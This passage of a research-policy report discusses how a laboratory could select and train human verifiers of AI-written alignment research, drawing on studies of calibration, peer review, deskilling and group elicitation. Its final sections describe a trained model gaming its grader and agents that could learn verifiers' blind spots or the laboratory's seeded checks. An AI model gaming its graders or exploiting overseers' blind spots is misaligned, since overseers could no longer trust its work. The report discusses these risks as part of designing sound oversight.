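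Restricted range can't be the whole explanation, though. Burgman and colleagues' participants had between 0 and 50 years of experience, and reputation still predicted accuracy only weakly. In the SCORE programme, beginners were about as good as experienced people at judging COVID-19 claims.

The simplest explanation for both sides is that knowledge helps a lot up to a point, after which more years add little unless they bring clear feedback. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* found this pattern in a test of research methods, where undergraduates averaged 59% and both doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers averaged 74%. The kind of training mattered more than seniority or whether people considered themselves experts. People with a first degree in a methods subject who said they were not experts scored 86%, while self-described experts scored 83% if their degree was in biology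 and 79% if it was in psychology.

If alignment research is similar, a laboratory should require verifiers to know enough to follow the work, perhaps giving extra weight to training in statistics and experimental design, but should not favor candidates for having more years of experience or publications beyond that. To set this minimum, it could give the same flawed papers to new graduates, doctoral students and senior researchers and see at what level the scores stop rising.

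## Whether judgment can be trained

If too few researchers reach this minimum, a laboratory has to train more. Training could improve calibration, discrimination or the number of errors a person finds, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others. Verifier C, who was 30 points too suspicious of every paper, could learn to state accurate probabilities without getting better at telling flawed papers from sound ones. Reviewers could also learn to reject more bad papers without finding what is wrong with them.

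### Learning to state accurate probabilities

Calibration seems the easiest part of judgment to improve. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 training sessions. In each session, people answered 200 general-knowledge questions, stated how likely each answer was to be right, and then received detailed feedback. They improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result.

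The learning may be so fast because one session contains enough information to reveal the problem. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of someone who is right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure. If that person says 80% on 40 of the 200 questions, they will get about 26 right instead of 32. The shortfall of 15 percentage points is more than twice the typical error from luck:

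√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.06

The person can then say 65% whenever they have that feeling, although the feeling itself is no more informative than before.

Different kinds of feedback improve different skills. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Calibration feedback improved their calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high. Stone and Opel (2000) used slides of art to compare feedback on people's own performance with teaching about the subject. The feedback improved calibration but not discrimination, and the teaching did the reverse. A verifier who can't tell good interpretability papers from bad ones probably needs to learn more about interpretability rather than probability.

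Training in calibration also carries over poorly to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. A later commercial course for 70 intelligence analysts reduced their overconfidence when estimating ranges but worsened their underconfidence when choosing between two answers. The course seems to have taught them to be less confident in general, rather than to recognise when they were likely to be right.

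Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration outside the laboratory. American forecasters have published probabilities of rain since 1965, and when they say 80%, it rains close to 80% of the time. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn the outcome. However, they also use computer models, so their record doesn't show how much of their calibration comes from practice.

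Calibration training may be less useful to a laboratory than its results suggest, because a laboratory with enough of a verifier's past verdicts can correct that verifier's probabilities itself. The training is more useful for new verifiers, who have no record yet, and for people who act on their own probabilities. Since the skill transfers poorly, they should probably practise by predicting the results of experiments rather than by answering general knowledge questions.

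### An hour of forecasting training

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour. The module taught them to start from how often similar events (the comparison class) had happened before. It also taught them to average independent estimates, use statistical models where these existed, change their minds in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and watch for common biases.

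In the first year, a separate group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases instead. Both kinds of training worked about equally well, so the project merged them. In the third year it added advice on politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want. The table shows average Brier scores, on the scale where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50:

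| Year | People, untrained and trained | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 and 232 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2 | 194 and 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 and 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 and 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

All four differences are statistically significant. After adjusting for question difficulty, they range from 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation between forecasters. The average trained forecaster therefore did better than roughly 61% to 73% of the untrained ones, which is a large gain for an hour of training. The training improved both calibration and discrimination.

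The trained group was ahead at the start of each season and still ahead at the end, about nine months later. It is less clear how long the benefit of a single hour's training would last, because returning volunteers stayed in the same group and trained again. In the third year, training improved returning volunteers' scores by 9% but newcomers' by only 3%, and the 3% could be due to chance. The analysis also left out people who answered 30 questions or fewer, so if training affected who dropped out, the comparison is no longer fully randomized.

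Practice alone did not seem to help much. In the second year, untrained people with a year of forecasting experience scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In three of the four years, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, which the researchers attributed to concentrated practice. But people who return to a question can also use newer information, as the earlier results on updating showed.

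In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principle they had used. Forecasts that used a comparison class scored 0.17 on average, against 0.42 for all labelled forecasts. This fits the idea that comparison classes are the most useful part of the training, but people may also have used them mainly on easier questions, where good historical figures existed. Labels can also make a principle look worse than it is. Forecasts labelled as post-mortems scored 1.04, probably because people write post-mortems after they have been wrong.

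### Training people out of biases

*Better forecasting* calls the project's training a rare exception, because there is little evidence that training against biases improves decisions. Merely telling people about a bias seems to help the least. Teaching them a procedure, such as considering why the opposite might be true, works better, although a review of methods for reducing confirmation bias found mixed effects at best.

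Some training has reduced bias in experiments. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that a single session with a computer game reduced several biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. An instructional video reduced them by at least 19% both times. The game gave people practice and personal feedback, which may be why it worked better at first.

These results come from tests written to reveal the biases that the training covered. A verifier reading a long paper gets no signal that confirmation bias is the problem. Satopää and colleagues found that even the Good Judgment Project's module worked mostly by reducing noise.

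### Training peer reviewers

The *BMJ* trial that sent reviewers three flawed papers also tested training (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). 609 reviewers agreed to take part. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on assessing clinical trials, another received the same material to study at home, and a control group received no training. The second paper arrived two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

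| Major errors found, out of 9 | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Study at home | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Schroter and colleagues conclude that the benefit of training had disappeared by the third paper, where the differences were no longer significant after adjustment. The trained reviewers' scores rose slightly, but the control group's rose more. The third paper may have been easier, or the untrained reviewers may have learned something from the first two.

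Training also made reviewers stricter. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. Rejection was the right answer, but because every paper was seriously flawed, the trial can't show whether trained reviewers had become better at telling sound papers from flawed ones or were just readier to criticise. The trained reviewers did not spend more time on the papers.

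Training raised editors' ratings of the reviews only slightly. On a scale of 1 to 5, the home-study group scored 0.29 higher than the control group, and the workshop group 0.16 higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that a gain of less than 0.4 would not matter. Yet 81% of workshop participants expected their reviews to improve, so a laboratory shouldn't judge a course by whether participants expect it to help.

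Feedback from editors did no better. *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two randomised trials at an emergency-medicine journal. In the larger one, which had usable data on 95 reviewers, ratings rose by 0.06 points for reviewers who received feedback and by 0.12 for the control group. Both groups could also read the other reviewers' comments and the editor's decision, so the control group could already learn what it had missed.

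*Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) reports a trial of mentoring at the same journal. The trial paired 24 new reviewers with some of the journal's best reviewers for their first three papers, and compared them with 22 new reviewers without mentors. The mentored reviewers scored 0.1 points higher, with a margin of error from −0.4 to 0.6, so the trial was too small to rule out a gain that editors would care about. The mentoring was also light, averaging 2.6 contacts over the three reviews.

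Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* combined ten randomised trials published up to April 2022:

| Outcome | Effect of training | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 9 | 3.25, against 2.7 without training | Low |
| Editors' ratings, one trial | 0.13 standard deviations higher (−0.07 to 0.33) | Low |
| Change in editors' ratings, five trials | 0.15 standard deviations lower (−0.39 to 0.10) | Low |
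| Agreement between grant reviewers after a video | 0.14 points (−0.07 to 0.35) | Very low |
| Agreement between grant reviewers after individual feedback | 0.18 points (−0.14 to 0.50) | Low |
| Completeness of published papers after emailed reminders to use checklists | 2 percentage points higher (−2 to 6) | Moderate |

The review concludes that training may lead to little or no improvement. Its figure for errors found comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers and matches the *BMJ* results for the third paper. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) reported that the video made 75 public health professors more accurate and more consistent in using a rating scale, but Cochrane considers the evidence on agreement too weak to rely on.

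A longer course has since had more encouraging results. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) followed 80 doctoral students in Berlin over about 18 weeks. The students had 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops, in which small groups reviewed papers under consideration at the *BMJ* with an experienced editor. Each student also wrote one review alone before the course and one after it. Two editors, who didn't know which was which, gave the later reviews an average of 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the earlier ones.

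The study had no control group, so the students may have improved for other reasons. They may also have learned what *BMJ* editors like to read. The study measured the quality of the reviews, but not how many errors the students found or whether the gain lasted. Even after the course, only 6% of the students received the top score, compared with 30% of the journal's own reviewers on the same papers.

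### Why forecasting training seems to work better

The gap between training in forecasting and training in error-finding is smaller than these conclusions suggest. Home study improved error-finding by about 0.5 standard deviations on the *BMJ*'s second paper, and each kind of training in the trial improved it by about 0.3 on the third, based on the standard deviation of scores on the first paper (1.9). Forecasters gained about as much. The forecasting result is more secure because it held in four successive years, while the error-finding result comes from one trial.

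Most of the disappointing results come from editors' ratings, which may be too noisy to show modest gains. An unreliable score shrinks the apparent effect of training:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

If training improved true skill by half a standard deviation, a trial would observe a smaller effect because its measure of skill would be imperfect. With the reliability of 0.88 that forecasters' scores had over a season, the observed effect would be 0.47 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If reviewers' ratings had a reliability of 0.30, the observed effect would be 0.27 and the trial would need about 210 people in each group. The mentoring trial had 46 people altogether, fewer than either case requires.

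Forecasters also get faster feedback than reviewers, so noise may not be the whole explanation. Houry and colleagues suggest that reviewers don't improve because journals give them little feedback, and give it long after they have finished thinking about the paper. Prompt feedback clearly helps with calibration, but it can't explain why trained forecasters beat untrained ones, because both groups saw their scores and the trained group was ahead from the start of the season.

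The number of repetitions doesn't explain it either, since trained forecasters made an average of 128 forecasts in the second year and untrained ones made 139. Repetition might still help people apply what they have learned, but reviewers get very little of it. The new reviewers in the mentoring trial completed about ten reviews each, and some took several years to do so.

The results best fit the explanation that training helps more when the task is narrow. A forecaster can look up a comparison class for almost any question, so one lesson helps repeatedly. Reviewing involves many unrelated skills, from spotting biased randomisation to knowing the earlier literature. In the one trial where training helped reviewers find more errors, both the training and the test covered only randomised trials. The feedback and mentoring programmes dealt with whatever papers the journal received.

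The evidence that narrow training works better than broad training is only suggestive, because the reviewer trials also differed in what they measured, and none deliberately varied how narrow the training was. If narrow training does work better, an hour on one common flaw, such as test questions leaking into training data, may help a verifier more than a general course on reviewing.

### How researchers learn judgment now

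Most scientists receive no formal training in judging research. In *The mBio Early-Career Editorial Board Reviewer Training Program*, Casadevall, Miles and colleagues (2024) write that most learned to review when a mentor asked for help or a journal contacted them, which they call inefficient and uneven. People learn to choose research questions in much the same way, by seeing which ideas their supervisor encourages.

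Alignment research relies on the same method. Fellowships such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. Their graduates may well have better judgment than other newcomers, but careful selection could explain some or all of the difference. To separate the effect of training from that of selection, a programme could choose at random among applicants who narrowly qualified and, a year later, test both those it admitted and those it turned away. There seems to be no published trial of this kind.

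Some parts of the apprenticeship have been tested, and the results are not very encouraging. The mentoring trial found no clear benefit. Houry and colleagues also cite a systematic review of journal clubs, where researchers meet to discuss a paper. The clubs improved people's knowledge of statistics and epidemiology, but not their skill at appraising papers. In another trial, practitioners who took a half-day workshop on critical appraisal gained knowledge but were no better at assessing a study's methods or how far its results would generalise.

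Mentors also use an exercise in which a student lists several research ideas, the mentor rates them, and the two discuss where they differ. This gives fast feedback, but it also teaches the student the mentor's mistakes.

In another exercise, a student reads a paper's methods, writes down a prediction of the result, and then reads on. This resembles calibration training more closely, because the feedback is immediate and comes from an experiment. But published papers mostly report successes, so students could do well just by predicting that the new method works. A laboratory's own records would be better, since they include the experiments that failed.

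The prediction exercise seems to be untested as a way of teaching research judgment, although a trial would take fairly little work. To detect an improvement from 50% to 60% in accuracy at picking the better of two methods, experimenters would need about 390 predictions from trained people and 390 from untrained people, and more if each person makes many predictions. At nine minutes per pair, the time taken by the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study, that is about 120 hours of testing, plus the time for training.

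### Losing skill to AI

Training might also have to make up for skills that people lose, or never gain, because AI does more of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. The centres used the system only on certain days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction.

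The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have paid less attention on days without it, rather than lost an ability.

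A later trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
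| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely. But the AI hadn't improved these doctors' results even while they were using it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors were still gaining experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

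There is more evidence about people who are still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on maths practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version that guided students instead of answering for them largely avoided this harm.

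AI help can also reduce how much professionals learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish the work significantly faster. The same review describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and most of the gain remained a week later.

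How people use the AI may explain the difference. In the second trial, people who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more able or motivated to begin with. *Borrowed or kept?* avoids this problem by assigning people a way of working. When people worked without the AI 20 minutes later, those who had been told to adopt its output reasoned worse than people who had never used it, but those who had first had to commit to their own position did not.

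Most of these studies measured performance minutes or days after people stopped using AI. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out, such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill. They do show that good work with AI is weak evidence of skill without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment by Wu, Belem and Fu (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026), predictions based on people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do alone.

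*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling (losing a skill) from never-skilling (never developing it), and the difference matters for a laboratory. Today's senior alignment researchers learned to debug experiments by doing it for years. If agents now do most of the debugging, senior researchers may get somewhat rusty, but newcomers may never learn what a suspicious result looks like.

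## How a laboratory could select and train its verifiers

If newcomers no longer get the practice that trained today's senior researchers, a laboratory can't rely on experience to supply its verifiers. It would have to look for good judges deliberately and keep them in practice. No laboratory seems to have published a full programme for this. A laboratory could combine methods that people have tried separately in fellowships, risk analysis and ordinary hiring, but nobody has tested the combination on AI-written research.

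### What fellowships and funders do now

AI safety fellowships come closest to testing research judgment. MATS now gives applicants for its empirical track one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned MATS analysis published outside the fellowship's website, covers the summer 2026 test. In that test, 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction, and mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted. The scores predicted who got ranked with an area under the curve of 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top score band and 12% of those in the bottom.

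This is weak evidence that the test measures good judgment. The mentors apparently knew the results, so the scores may have influenced their rankings, which are themselves only opinions. The fellowship had barely begun, so nobody could compare the scores with the fellows' work. The test was also easy to cheat on. The 24 applicants whom the organisers flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top band's 64.4. A laboratory would have to supervise a test like this so that the scores didn't partly reflect the AI's ability.

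The fellowship's coding test predicted who would be admitted much better than it predicted who would do well, which is a warning against trusting any test too early. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test predicted admission in three earlier cohorts with areas under the curve of 0.70 to 0.78, but its correlations with mentors' later ratings of the fellows were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The combined correlation was about −0.09, with a margin of error of 0.14. The correlations may be low partly because mentors rated only people who got in, and those who got in with weak coding scores presumably had other strengths.

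The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in the three cohorts, though with samples this small, random numbers would explain about 5–10%. The ratings were also crude. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single general impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation (MATS, 2026). Ratings like these can't separate good judgment from a good general impression.

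Anthropic says it chooses fellows much more for their ability to carry out research than for their credentials. More than 200 people have taken part in its programme since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows have joined the company. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentors, so the four-month programme probably gives fellows more practice at carrying out research than at setting its direction.

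The Alignment Project, a government-backed funder, still treats the selection and organisation of judges as a research problem. It wants to fund studies of whether to give less weight to poorly calibrated raters, whether raters should discuss their preferences first, and how long they should take. It also wants trials of people auditing AI agents' work, and notes that auditors will often be unfamiliar with the code they review.

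### Material for a test

A laboratory that runs AI agents already has much of what it needs for a better test, and its own unpublished experiments are the easiest material to use. To measure how well candidates predict results, the laboratory gives them descriptions of two methods, without the results, and asks how likely each is to perform better. The experiments are already done, so the main work left is writing fair descriptions and repeating some runs to check that the better result wasn't luck. The set of experiments should include plenty of failures.

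These items leak easily, because internal candidates may have heard the results, and an item is useless once the laboratory publishes the result. Items also become outdated. If a method helped last year's models but wouldn't help this year's, the test would penalise the candidates whose knowledge was most current.

A laboratory can test whether candidates find errors by giving them AI-written reports with planted flaws. It also needs sound reports, to measure false alarms. Each report takes about an hour to read. Preparing a flawed one takes longer, because somebody has to plant the flaw, confirm that it changes the conclusion, and rerun the code so that the logs match the altered report. If the logs didn't match, candidates could find the flaw just by comparing the numbers.

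A person who plants many flaws will develop habits that regular test-takers learn to recognise. Several people should therefore share the job, and the laboratory should keep adding real errors that its verifiers have caught and confirmed. Real errors also keep the test up to date as agents' mistakes change.

A laboratory could test direction-setting by asking candidates to rank research proposals, then having agents carry out a sample of them over the next few months. The sample would have to be random and include proposals that the candidates ranked low. Model fees are small, but the wait is long. Nobody can leak the answers, because nobody knows them yet. But a good idea may fail because an agent carried it out badly, and a later generation of agents might get a different result. The outcome also depends on a measure that somebody chose, so the test can show who picks promising approaches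 but not who picks important problems.

### How long the test should be

For a candidate who is right a share p of the time, the number of items needed for a margin of error m is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If p is about 70%, as it might be for a good judge, the test has to be long. The hours assume nine minutes per item, the time that researchers took to compare two methods in Wen, Si and colleagues' study:

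| Items | Hours per candidate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | ±20 points |
| 40 | 6 | ±14 points |
| 143 | 21.5 | ±7.5 points |
| 323 | 48 | ±5 points |

With seeded reports that take an hour each, 143 items would take three and a half weeks of full-time work.

Asking verifiers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts makes each item more informative. If suspicion follows the normal curves of signal detection theory, finely graded answers give the same precision with about a third fewer items, or 94 instead of 143. The actual reduction would be smaller, because people tend to use only a few round numbers.

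A laboratory also needs less precision to choose a good candidate than to know how good that candidate is. Suppose 20 people apply, and their true accuracy averages 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a 40-item test, the top scorer will get about 77% on average. But luck explains most of the spread in scores, and only about 29% of the variance comes from skill. The best estimate of the top scorer's true accuracy is therefore:

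60% + 0.29 × (77% − 60%) = 65%

The laboratory would have found somebody better than the average applicant, but it would be badly mistaken to expect 77% accuracy from that person in daily work. If all 20 applicants took the 143-item test, the top scorer would get about 72% and have a true accuracy of about 67%. The longer test would raise the true accuracy of the person chosen by only about two points, and it would take 429 hours of candidates' time instead of 120.

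Testing in stages gets most of this improvement in less time. All 20 candidates could take 40 items, and the best five could take another 143. This would take about 227 hours, and the person with the best combined score would again have a true accuracy of about 67%. But the first stage would eliminate the best candidate about a third of the time.

Pooling saves even more time when the laboratory only needs a group's average accuracy, as when it tests whether a training course works. Ten people could each judge 14 or 15 different items in a little over two hours, and the estimate of their average accuracy would be about as precise as an estimate of one person's accuracy from 143 items.

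### Interviews, ability tests and credentials

Personnel psychologists have compared ways of hiring for about a century, and they recently revised their conclusions. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier reviews had overestimated how well most methods predict job performance. Employers see only how the people they hire perform, which hides part of a test's value, so reviewers had adjusted the correlations between test scores and performance upwards. They took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants. But about 80% of studies tested people who already had the job and had usually been hired on some other basis, so their correlations needed little or no adjustment.

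The table compares the new correlations with job performance, which appear in Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, with those from a well-known 1998 review. Results vary between workplaces, so the last column gives the value that about nine in ten workplaces would exceed:

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in nine workplaces out of ten |
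|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

A later estimate for ability tests is lower still, at 0.23. If a laboratory hired whichever of ten applicants scored highest in a structured interview, that person would on average perform about 0.65 standard deviations better than a typical applicant. If it hired the one with the most years of experience, the gain would be about 0.11 standard deviations.

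In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. A laboratory might ask candidates to describe a result they stopped believing and what changed their minds. It could also give them all the same short report and ask what would make them reject it. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people who considered a wider range of reasons made more accurate predictions, so interviewers could score the range of reasons a candidate gives as well as the verdict.

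The figures are a less reliable guide to hiring verifiers than to hiring in general. Studies of hiring mostly measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor may rate a pleasant colleague who misses errors above an awkward one who finds them. This could inflate the figures for interviews more than those for work samples, because interviewers and supervisors may like the same people. The tests made from experiments and seeded reports are work samples, and the laboratory can check whether they predict how well verifiers find errors, rather than how supervisors rate them.

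The methods also work better together. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across all combinations of five common methods, including ability tests and structured interviews. A laboratory could ignore seniority and start with a short knowledge test to exclude people who couldn't follow the work. It could then use the 40-item test and a structured interview to choose who takes the longer test.

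### Judging in groups

Even well-chosen verifiers will be wrong fairly often, so the most important claims should go to a group. The IDEA protocol, which Australian researchers developed for questions in conservation and biosecurity, is a tested way to organise one. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate. Each member studies the question alone and gives a lowest, highest and best estimate.
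2. Discuss. Members see everyone's estimates and question one another's reasons and evidence.
3. Estimate. Each member privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. Aggregate. The organisers average the final estimates, so nobody has to agree.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 14 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many starfish a survey would find. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds of estimates. Of the 44 who changed a best estimate after discussion, 36 became more accurate.

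Averaging people's judgments reduced error more than discussion did. Before discussion, the median error was 0.042 for individuals and 0.032 for group averages. Discussion then reduced the groups' error to 0.027. For routine reports, a laboratory could therefore skip the meeting and average independent verdicts. Neither experience nor self-rated knowledge was clearly related to accuracy, and none of the most accurate people had been recommended by their peers.

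The protocol has also done well at judging research. In Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, five groups of five people judged whether 25 published findings, mostly from psychology, had replicated. Their combined judgments were right 84% of the time. Some participants may already have known the results, which were public, and many were psychologists. The Center for Open Science reports that groups using the same procedure in the later SCORE programme had a success rate of 76% by the measure on which they did best. The 76% figure is probably a better guide to how well the protocol would work on new research.

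In workshops, groups averaged a little under half an hour per claim. A group of five would therefore spend about two and a half person-hours on each claim, so a laboratory would have to reserve the procedure for important claims, such as those in a safety case. The laboratory should also test the procedure on its own material first, because short discussions between pairs in TASTE did not make researchers agree more with outsiders.

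Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, recommend groups of three to seven people with varied backgrounds, and hiding who gave which score so that nobody defers to a senior member. They accept that nobody has shown how well this works in peer review. A laboratory that put beginners and experienced people in one group might lose some of the beginners' independent views. In Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, beginners changed their estimates more after discussion than experienced people did, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

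Averaging would be a mistake when one member finds a fatal flaw that the others missed. If four people give a report a 10% chance of being unsound and one gives it 95%, the average is 27%, which might be low enough for the report to pass. The programme should therefore add a rule that a specific flaw overrides the average if a second person can confirm it. This rule is a proposal and not part of IDEA.

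The laboratory could give more weight to members with better records. In tests by Colson and Cooke, this usually did better than equal weighting on held-out questions, though its calibration was worse. It makes sense to start with equal weights and set separate weights for each kind of task only once members have judged enough items.

### Keeping verifiers in practice

Verifiers need test items in their daily work as well as before they are hired, partly because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Suppose each verifier gets two test reports a week among the real ones, and half of the test reports have a seeded flaw. If each test report takes an hour, they take up about 5% of a verifier's time. After a year, each verifier will have judged 50 flawed reports, enough to estimate a hit rate of 70% to within about 13 percentage points. Ten verifiers together will have judged 500, enough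 to estimate the team's rate to within about 4 points. The laboratory would therefore detect a decline across the whole team long before it could be sure of a decline in one person.

Somebody outside the team has to keep a list of the seeded reports and withdraw each one as soon as the verifier has judged it. Otherwise a false result could end up in a safety case, or agents could learn from it.

Verifiers should see the answer the same day, while they still remember their reasoning. Feedback should also separate skill from strictness, because a verifier who misses flaws may only need to flag more reports. If several verifiers miss the same kind of flaw, the laboratory could give them a short training session on it.

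A laboratory would need to set aside time for verifiers to practice without AI. They could judge one report in ten without AI help, and on the others record a verdict before seeing the AI's comments. Newcomers could spend some of their first months debugging experiments themselves, even though agents would be faster. This would reduce output somewhat, and no study shows how much practice people need to develop or keep the skill of judging research unaided. Verifiers' scores on the unaided reports would show whether they were practicing enough.

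### Training AI on a few experts' judgments

A laboratory could use good verifiers' judgments to train the agents as well as to approve or reject finished work, but ordinary training needs far more judgments than people can supply. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to reduce the number needed. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for the first experiment in an alignment project, using about 300 proposals from MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, took the place of a human expert and gave each plan a written critique and a score.

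Training directly on Opus's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the average score by 18 points out of 100. The researchers then tried to get the same improvement with fewer judgments from Opus. The simplest method, letting Haiku grade its own plans with Opus's instructions, achieved 39% of the improvement. After a few hundred training steps, though, the scores Opus gave began to fall, because Haiku was learning to write plans that scored well with the grader but not with Opus. Rewriting the grading instructions with a rubric based on Opus's critiques did no better, at about 35%.

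The researchers succeeded by training a copy of Haiku to imitate Opus's critiques and using it as the grader. They regularly collected new critiques of the latest plans and retrained the grader. This achieved the full improvement with about a tenth as many judgments.

In a second experiment, on short stories, critiques were more useful than scores. A grader that learned only from scores stopped being useful within 200 steps of each update, while one that learned only from critiques did as well as one that had both. If the same is true of people, verifiers could skip the scoring and spend their time explaining what is wrong.

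A tenth of 100,000 judgments is still about 10,000. At nine minutes each, they would take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year. The study also covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Ye and Benton accept that a model is a simpler expert than a person, so human verifiers might have to supply more judgments.

Even so, methods like this make good judges more valuable, because each judgment influences ten times as much training. A judge's mistakes spread just as efficiently. Ye and Benton measured success by Opus's scores, so a model that achieved the full improvement had also learned to write whatever Opus overrated. If a human expert overrated plans with large datasets, every agent trained on that expert's critiques would propose large datasets, and the expert would approve. It would be well worth spending 227 hours to choose the person who will spend 1,500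 hours writing the critiques, and safer to divide the critiques among several people who make different mistakes.

### Objections to the programme

Verifiers who do well on today's reports may do badly on those of much more capable agents. The laboratory can check this only as each new generation of agents arrives, by giving the same verifiers its reports and seeing whether the best verifiers still do best. With 20 verifiers, an observed correlation of 0.6 between their scores on two generations could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, so several laboratories would need to combine their results. If future agents use concepts that nobody can follow, a good record on earlier generations will be little help.

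Agents may also learn their verifiers' blind spots. Ye and Benton could see their plans getting worse because they had a better judge to compare with, but a laboratory has no better judge than its best verifiers. It could keep some verifiers' judgments out of the agents' training and have those verifiers score a sample of the agents' work. If the verifiers whose judgments train the agents approve more and more of the work while the others don't, the agents are probably learning to please particular people. This comparison would not reveal a blind spot that all the verifiers share. Seeded flaws can, but only for kinds of error that somebody has thought of. The laboratory must also keep test reports out of the agents' training data, or the agents could learn which errors it checks for.

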